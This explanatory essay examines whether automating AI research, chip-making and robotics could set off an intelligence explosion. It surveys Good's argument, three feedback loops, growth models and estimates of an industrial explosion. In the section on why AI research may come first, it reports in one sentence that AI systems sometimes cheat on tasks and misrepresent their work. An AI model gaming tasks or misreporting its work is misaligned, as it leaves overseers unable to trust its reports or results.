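# Whether software and robotics automation could lead to superintelligence

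## What automation, superintelligence and feedback loops mean here

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, whether as one system or a group of systems. Nobody has built it. Whether automation could lead to it is an old question, but it has recently become a practical one because AI companies now use AI to make AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Factories have used robots for physical work since the early 1960s. If machines take over enough of the work that produces better machines, each improvement might bring the next one sooner, until years of progress happen in months. This is called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether one is likely,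 and whether software alone could drive it or chips, factories and robots would have to multiply too.

### How far above human level

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than one brain in many fields, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

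*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher bar for superintelligence and separates it more sharply from human-level ability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

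"Human level" has no agreed meaning either. Expert surveys commonly ask about machines that match or beat an ordinary worker in most occupations, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A system could pass that mark and remain well short of superintelligence, so a forecast date for human-level AI should not be read as one for superintelligence. The gap may still be small, because software can be copied perfectly and runs faster on better hardware. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each working at many times human speed, would together amount to superintelligence.

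### Automating a job and automating improvement

Suppose a factory installs a robot that welds car doors twice as fast as a person. Output doubles once, but the robot doesn't improve after that. Any further gain depends on the engineers who design welding robots, and they work no faster than before.

AI research and development, or AI research for short, is the work of making better AI: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training models and evaluating them. Automating it differs from automating a job like welding because the product is a better AI system, which can then do the same work. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the design of more capable successors, which then contribute more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing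 all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or explode.

Loops of this kind have existed for a long time without any explosion. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research may differ in how much of the work machines would do. To see why the share matters, suppose a research project consists of ten equal tasks that must be done in sequence. If a machine does one of them instantly, the project still takes nine-tenths of the old time, a speed-up of about 11 per cent. If the machine does nine, the speed-up is tenfold. The pace of human work stops limiting the project only when the machine does all ten. Real research is less rigid, since people can work in parallel and move to whatever the machine leaves undone, but the last few unautomated tasks can still slow the whole project.

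### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of the idea. Good's own passage is three sentences long. With its unspoken steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself, since people designed it.
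4. The better machine could repeat the step, and so could each of its successors.
5. The steps are large enough and quick enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and declined to guess on what principles. In the paper's best-known line, he called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, though Vinge keeps it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

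Few people dispute that designing machines takes intellect, but most of the other steps in Good's argument have critics. The claim that a machine could surpass humans at everything requires a common measure of intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of Good's case, openly assumes that such a measure exists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this assumption on the grounds that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities and gives no natural yardstick for machines. Even if this is right, the feedback loop could still start, because a machine that outdid people at AI research and little else could design its successor. A separate argument would be needed to show that machines would also surpass people at everything else.

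A second dispute is about what it takes to turn a design into a working machine. Developers have to train the new system on chips that someone has to manufacture, and the research behind the design needs experiments. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that Good's passage leaves out: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time.

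Machines could keep improving forever and still gain only a limited amount of ability. Suppose the first new machine gains 10 points of ability over its designer, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its parent, but the total gain never passes 20 points. If the gains are instead 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, they also shrink every time, but their sum has no upper limit. Ord makes growth without limit one of the two conditions for the most extreme kind of explosion. Good's reasoning establishes at most that each machine could improve on the last, which is true in both cases.

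In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the speed and length of the process. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but objects that long-sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and nobody has supplied evidence strong enough to match it. The objection is strongest against versions in which superintelligence arrives within months. Chalmers makes a much weaker claim, which one can accept without expecting a sudden explosion. In that version, human-level AI arrives within centuries and each later stage within decades, unless disaster, loss of interest or a deliberate ban intervenes.

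Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's forecast of the timing but doesn't affect the underlying argument.

### The loops

Good wrote about machines designing machines as if it were one activity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides it into three feedback loops, according to which part of AI production the machines improve.

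In the software loop, AI systems do the research that an AI company's staff do now, using the chips the company already has. This research produces better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run a model, which yield a more capable AI system to do the next round of research. A round takes about three months, mainly because training a new leading model takes that long. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time.

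The chip-technology loop applies the same kind of intellectual labour to hardware. It covers research at NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. This research produces chips that do more calculations per second, without any increase in the number of factories. Manufacturers can begin printing some new designs within weeks, but printing enough to matter takes many months. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly a year to match the number of AI chips already in existence.

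In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do the physical work too. They mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip factories. This produces more chips for training and running more AI, which designs better robots. Each round of the loop takes years because new chip factories take years to build.

Chip production would draw on a wider loop, in which robots use machinery, materials and energy to build more robots and machinery. If the supply of materials keeps up, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, or more than twice as many if they also improve the designs. Each round of the loop takes one robot doubling time, which is the time an automated industry needs to double its robots and the machinery they depend on. No industry yet runs this loop without people, so every figure for the doubling time is an estimate. Growth that accelerates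 through this loop is called an industrial explosion, and it could raise the output of many goods besides chips.

Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research relies more on skills that experts at other firms pass on in person, and its experiments are physical. Chip production also needs capable robots. Since the earlier loops would keep running as later ones began, there are three types of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all of this and an expansion of chip production. If the software loop is too weak to sustain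 itself, the other two types are still possible, because it could contribute to a combination of loops that is strong enough.

### Effective compute

Researchers compare gains in software and chips by converting both into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company doubles its chips and also finds algorithms that get the same result from a third of the calculations. Its effective compute grows sixfold (2 × 3), so it can do what would have taken six times as many chips with the old algorithms.

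Genewein and colleagues multiply three such factors to get a yearly growth rate. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. This gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. All three numbers are uncertain, especially the last, for which they also cite a sixfold estimate that would double the total.

If the stock of chips is frozen, effective compute grows only through better algorithms. At threefold a year, it takes just over two years to grow tenfold, compared with about one year when all three factors are growing. A software intelligence explosion therefore has to make up for the missing hardware growth before effective compute can grow faster than it does with all three.

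Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. This does not mean that intelligence increased a thousandfold. Ord makes a related criticism of several mathematical models of recursive self-improvement. These models track how efficiently AI runs, so they describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and each AI worker may be no more intelligent than before.

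### Steady, exponential and faster growth

Whether a loop produces an explosion depends on how the gains add up over time. In the table below, three quantities begin at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The first grows by 1 every two years. The second doubles every two years. The third also doubles, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, one year, six months, three months.

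| Time elapsed | Steady | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The last column comes from a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. AI researchers double the speed of computer chips. They then run on the faster chips and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. All three columns have the same values at the start and end of the first two years, and nearly all the growth in the third comes in the final months. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

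The curve is worth taking seriously even if growth never becomes infinite. The infinity appears because the rounds become endlessly short, and Ord shows that it disappears if the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, has a minimum. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. For example, if a quantity starts at 2 and each round takes a year and squares the previous level, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, but it stays finite. This is the more plausible form of very fast growth for AI, since training runs and chip factories will probably always need some time.

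Fast growth also tends to end. World population grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century, and a 1960 paper extrapolated the curve to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a period of accelerating growth is weak evidence about how long the acceleration will last. For AI, how long it lasts depends largely on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply, and on how far away the physical limits are.

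There are roughly three views on where automation leads. The first is that AI that automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone, using more or less the chips that already exist. The second is that software gains will fall short on their own, and that the decisive acceleration will come only when AI and robots also improve chips, build factories and make more robots. The third is that AI will matter about as much as the internet or smartphones did and will spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues call this third view "normal technology", a phrase they borrow from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

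## The view that automating software work is enough

People who hold this view think that the chips already in data centres could take AI far beyond its present level, once AI systems do the research that finds better ways to use them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that systems able to do all AI research could start a runaway feedback loop, with extremely fast progress and no additional chips. They think researchers could find ways around both the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of large experiments. More chips would speed up progress further, but because an explosion wouldn't need new factories, it could begin inside a single company as soon as its AI systems were good enough.

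### Why AI research may come first

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect machines to take over AI research before most other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. Much of it has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. AI companies also know this job better than any other, because their own staff do it and leave detailed records. To automate drug discovery, they would have to get the data and expertise from somewhere else. And a company that automated AI research would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

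Quick checks let an AI system test an idea and move on, and they also help developers train the system. In mathematics and coding, models now improve by attempting problems many times and learning from the attempts that succeed, which works only if success is easy to tell from failure. Thirty-five Chinese researchers make a similar point in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). They see coding as the clearest route to self-improvement because tests give immediate feedback, whereas feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

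A fast test is useful only if it measures the right thing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that high benchmark scores don't always make real projects go faster. Some research decisions have no quick test. A company choosing which idea should get a month of its computing power may not learn for a long time whether it chose well. Decisions like this could be among the last to be automated and could delay the rest. Chan and colleagues still think the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously.

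### How the loop would work

If a company trains a model that does AI research as well as its best human experts, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock.

Each software advance the copies make can increase how much work they can do. If a model needs half as many calculations to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If a better training method produces a more capable model, each copy can do more, even if the number of copies stays the same. The company can use the improved system for the next round of software work almost immediately.

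Chan and colleagues treat more copies and better copies alike in their calculations by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a more capable model would contribute more than the calculation allows. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems can improve one another through data, specialisation and division of labour among many agents, as well as by writing better code.

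This workforce could grow as models become cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Cottier and colleagues, which found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slower rate, a fixed budget buys a hundred times as much AI labour after about two years, and at the faster rate after about eight months. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so software improvements alone would take longer to achieve this. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

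Chan and colleagues also offer a thought experiment. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a much larger or faster workforce should speed it up. The comparison is fair for speed but weaker for numbers, because a company that loses most of its staff has to drop valuable projects, while one that adds staff already has its best projects under way. The extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

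### Twenty million researchers

The workforce could be very large from the beginning. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To convert this into workers, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day:

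10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The paper estimates the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The estimate assumes that a system with expert-level ability would need no more computing power to run than current systems. It might need much more if it were a larger model or had to reason for longer. If it needed a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still far more than any company employs. The estimate also uses all the computing power that OpenAI has for running models, but customers would want some of it.

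The bigger problem is that 20 million researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments, and some steps in research can't start until others finish. The estimate is good evidence that AI labour would be plentiful, but it doesn't follow that research would go thousands of times faster.

### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all four frictions that Good's argument leaves out, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

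Historical data suggest that a fully automated workforce could grow quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, although the estimates vary widely. The evidence on computing power is mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as fast as the models they are meant to improve. After 2028, the supply of internet data is on course to fall short of what even the current pace of progress requires. Developers can replace some of this data with examples that models generate and check themselves, which should work better for AI research than for biology. Training runs take time, but developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

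The claim with the least support is that an explosion could happen even if some tasks are hard to automate. For this, Chan and colleagues rely on a theoretical model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which automation can produce an explosion despite such tasks if it spreads fast enough. That model includes automated research on hardware as well as software, so it can't establish that automating software alone would be enough. There is also no good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

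They describe a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence. They conclude that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, although newer systems are probably getting close.

### How much progress would fit into a year

A loop could sustain itself for a while and still stop after a modest gain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model to estimate how large the gain would be. The model starts at the moment when AI systems can do all AI research, and three factors decide what happens next:

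- The initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once the company puts these systems to work.
- The returns to research effort, which determine whether progress then accelerates or fades.
- The distance to the limits of software, which is how much more efficient AI could become before there is nothing left to gain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the efficiency of AI software normally triples every year, and automation makes progress five times faster. The first year then brings five triplings, or a 243-fold gain, and more if the pace rises during the year. But if software can improve only a thousandfold in total, even a faster explosion ends at that limit.

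Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of AI progress at the recent rate. That rate includes progress from additional chips, but in their model all the gains come from software. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

These are demanding targets. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. If software now improves threefold a year, it would have to improve about six times as fast to fit three years of progress into one, and about 21 times as fast to fit in ten.

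The probabilities depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's judgement, because they chose plausible ranges for the inputs and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. They also hold the stock of chips constant, which probably makes the estimates too low, because companies would keep buying chips during an explosion. Their assumption of a sudden start could make the estimates too high. If AI takes over research gradually, it may use up some of the easier improvements before automation is complete, leaving fewer for the explosion itself.

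The range for the limits of software is especially speculative. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases it on what various people said when asked how AI might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed it was fair to criticize the range as much too narrow, with too little probability on really dramatic explosions. Widening the range at the lower end as well would make small explosions more likely too.

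Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result from a simpler calculation, in which the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. But their calculation leaves out bottlenecks and assumes that returns to research effort stay at their estimated historical level.

### Degrees of self-improvement

All of these calculations assume full automation, but today's AI systems do only part of the work. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed scales for the stages in between. Such scales are useful because people use "self-improvement" to mean different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July, lists four uses of the term: a model that revises its own answer, a model that trains on its own output, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that does AI research. Some companies count any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others count only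 a fully autonomous process, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

The most widely reported scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, whose authors include researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes their interest in self-improvement as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing advanced models. The scale has five levels:

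1. AI carries out improvements that people have designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it will learn next.
4. AI decides how it will adapt after its release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The group sorted 491 existing papers into levels by the kind of improvement each one deals with. The Rundown AI reports that 75.4 per cent were at the first two levels and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at the fifth. A paper can be at the fifth level without presenting a system that designs better successors, and nobody has yet worked out how to sustain gains over successive generations of models.

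*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of improvement. At the lowest, an agent adapts within one task. At the next, a fixed procedure updates the agent between tasks. At the highest, experience also changes the procedure. Suppose a coding agent gets better at fixing bugs by keeping notes on those it has fixed. It is at the second level if the way it takes notes stays the same, and reaches the highest if it also finds a better way to take notes and keeps using it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) applies a similar test to robots on a scale from 0 to 5, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) divides the path into seven milestones.

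Many current systems improve only the parts around a model, such as its instructions, tools or memory, and leave the model itself unchanged. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its method at the first three of the Chinese group's levels and does not claim to reach the fifth. Such improvements can be useful without contributing much to the next generation of models.

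The five levels measure who makes the decisions, not how fast AI improves. Even at level 5, people could set the objectives, protect the tests, control the computing power and veto a release. A level 5 system might improve slowly, while a level 2 system that did most of a company's research could speed up that research a great deal. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe depends on how much of the work machines do and how well they do it, so it could run while people still choose the goals.

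AI companies' own safety policies, three of which The Rundown AI summarises, come closer to measuring this. One of OpenAI's warning signs is generations of improvement consistently taking a fifth as long as they did in 2024. If that happens, its policy is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research sharply accelerates progress. The company admits that this threshold has been hard to apply. Google DeepMind asks whether AI could fully automate the work of an AI capabilities team at about the same total cost.

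Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, proposes regulations that become stricter as AI takes over more of the research process. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra rules, while systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The article would in principle ban any unsupervised development of full self-improvement. It describes the publicly known cases so far as partial or weak self-improvement.

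### Who holds the view

Several people at leading AI companies take the possibility seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote Chan and colleagues' article. Anthropic says in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend, with enough computing power, points to a system that could design its own successor. It adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. The condition about computing power matters because someone could expect AI to build its successors without thinking that today's chips would be enough.

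Some start-ups have made self-improvement their main business. Recursive announced $650 million in funding in May 2026 and called self-improvement "the fastest path to superintelligence", according to *Recursive emerges from stealth with $650M for self-improving AI* (2026). *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the company's valuation at $4.65 billion. Sakana AI has opened a laboratory in Tokyo for the same purpose. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* presents building AI in Japan as a constraint that favours elegant methods over scale. A company with fewer chips than its rivals has reason to hope that better software can make up the difference.

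Chinese developers are also interested in self-improving AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, calls self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI but warns that it could weaken human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

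These companies have a financial interest in the idea. If investors believe that the first company to automate AI research will leave the others far behind, they have a reason to fund the leaders at almost any price. Chow notes that critics have called the companies' warnings about self-improvement marketing hype. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) goes further and argues that expensive safety reviews protect the leading companies, because smaller rivals can't afford them. It questions the motives of the chip-maker Nvidia just as much, since Nvidia plays down the dangers and would lose sales if AI development slowed. But the warnings could also cost the companies money. Anthropic has called for an option to pause AI development worldwide, and a pause would restrict its own business.

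Many people outside the companies also think a software intelligence explosion is possible. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues built their scenario *AI 2027* around automated AI research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that companies are getting much closer to large leaps in self-improvement, and that attempting this is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Organisations that campaign on or research AI risk also stand to gain if people take the danger seriously, though usually much less money is involved.

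The outside support is less independent than it may appear from the number of publications, because the same people wrote several of them. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, co-wrote the 2025 article with Eth, the model with Houlden and the account of three kinds of explosion, and both he and Eth are among Chan's co-authors. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more cautious in the same Associated Press report, which Fortune published. Developers have used older models to help build newer ones for years, and according to Thickstun, experiments in which AI trains and improves other AI have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

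The companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the matter. Researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between human staff, experiments and AI labour to estimate how strong the feedback loop would be. Companies publish some figures voluntarily, but the reporting is patchy, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making it compulsory.

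## The view that chips, factories and robots matter most

A software intelligence explosion could stall because the easier improvements run out, or because research needs more experiments than existing chips can run. People who put most weight on the physical economy think progress could continue anyway, with AI and robots building more chips and the power stations to run them. They don't all expect software to fail. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote much of the case for a software intelligence explosion, has also written about these physical feedback loops. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Chip design and chip production later drive progress, slowly at first and then extremely fast.

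### How robots could contribute to superintelligence

Robots that lay cables or load furnaces could make AI more capable indirectly, by helping to build chip factories. The extra chips would let developers train larger models, run more copies of them and test more ideas at once. Robots could also build power stations for data centres, and laboratories for the physical experiments that chip research needs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, suggests that some technologies may not advance faster until this construction is under way, because researchers won't have the equipment for their experiments.

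Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before reaching the limit set by energy captured on Earth. They count each thousandfold increase as roughly one jump like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so this growth would equal a little under two jumps. Better chip technology might add another factor of a million, or two more jumps. They describe these numbers as very rough.

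The physical loop might not speed AI up at first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware already grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. An automated industry that doubled once a year would grow more slowly. But AI spending can grow this fast only while AI is a small part of the economy. After that, an expanding industry could keep the supply of chips growing, and could accelerate that growth if the industry's doubling time fell to a few months.

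### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems can follow what they do, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could begin before robots are good enough to replace people. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold, an estimate they reach by multiplying three gains. Individual workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The number of manual workers doubles as people who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work.

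2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes a much smaller gain in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of such gaps, since the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors. The two measures of productivity differ, but replacing the 200 per cent gain with 17 per cent would cut the total from tenfold to a little under fivefold. Also, doubling the number of workers doubles output only if they have enough machines and materials.

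The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work. The feedback loop can work if factories together produce everything they are made of, even if no single robot can copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machine tools that cut parts for motors, and another the steel for both. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because existing workplaces suit human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other designs to be more efficient.

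The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria populations double in hours, while fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. This stage is far more speculative than the other two. Flies and rats only reproduce themselves, and they eat food that other organisms have made, whereas the machines would have to reproduce a modern economy from raw materials.

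### How long robots would take to double

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people doing most of the work. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how much faster a doubling could be if AI controlled today's machinery as skillfully as people control their bodies.

The first method estimates how long factories would take to produce new buildings and machinery worth as much as those they already have. In 2022, US manufacturers held about $2.08 of buildings and machinery for every $1 of value they produced that year. If all their output were new buildings and machinery, they would double their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI managers could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

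The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it earns this back in five months. However, today's price applies only if existing factories can make the robot, and doubling the total number of robots would require building new factories much faster than anyone does now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years. They then lower it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's cost.

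Their main text gives a figure of about a year, though an appendix says "a few years". Either would be much faster than today, and the pace would probably increase. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before robots become cheap enough to make that their growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. This assumes that everything else robots depend on, such as factories and power stations, gets cheaper at the same rate.

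### A slower loop with better odds

The physical loop would start later than the software loop, partly because physical work is more varied, and it would also be slower. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system once it has trained it, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robots take between one and four years.

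Yet in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that self-improvement is more likely to sustain itself in physical industry than in software. Twice as many AI researchers may not make twice as many discoveries, because researchers make the easy ones first. But robots that build robots can keep doubling in number at a steady rate without new ideas, as long as they have the materials.

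Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent for software alone, 80 per cent for chip production alone and 90 per cent for all the loops together. These percentages are their own judgement and exclude anything people might do to slow the loops, such as regulation or war. They also don't measure speed. A loop that is almost certain to sustain itself but takes years to complete each cycle could bring less progress in its first decade than a weaker one that takes months.

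### An economy that builds itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for the online publication AI Frontiers, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The estimate comes from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Here is a made-up economy with only two industries:

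| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 120 | 80 |
| Materials used up each year | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Output each year | 500 tonnes of materials | 100 machines |

The two industries use up all 500 tonnes of materials. If a tenth of the 200 machines wear out each year, 20 of the 100 new machines replace them and the other 80 increase the stock by 40 per cent. If 48 of these extra machines go to the materials industry and 32 to the machine industry, both industries grow by 40 per cent and can do the same again next year. At this rate the economy doubles in about two years.

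In general, the growth rate g has to satisfy this equation for every product:

yearly output = amount used up + replacement of worn-out stock + g × stock in use

For machines, this is 100 = 0 + 20 + 0.4 × 200. The growth rate depends on how the machines are divided between industries. If 150 of the machines were in the materials industry and only 50 in the machine industry, the economy would have materials to spare but make about 62 machines a year, so its stock of machines would grow by only 21 per cent. The calculation finds the mix that lets all the industries grow together as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this for any number of industries.

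The toy economy has no workers. In the real economy, most of the 80 extra machines would stand idle because there would be nobody to operate them, and factories can't make more workers. Binder thinks this is why the real economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could operate the machines, factories could make the operators too, and it would be worth reinvesting far more.

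Binder applies the method to about 400 American industries, using their production methods from 2017. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds complications one at a time. These are its results for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 0.85 | 10 months |
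| The cost of robots and computing power | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The calculation assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000. Binder's article says robots and chips ten times as expensive would make no significant difference, but the series shows a large one. With factories running as they do today, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1, though the economy would still grow many times faster than it does now.

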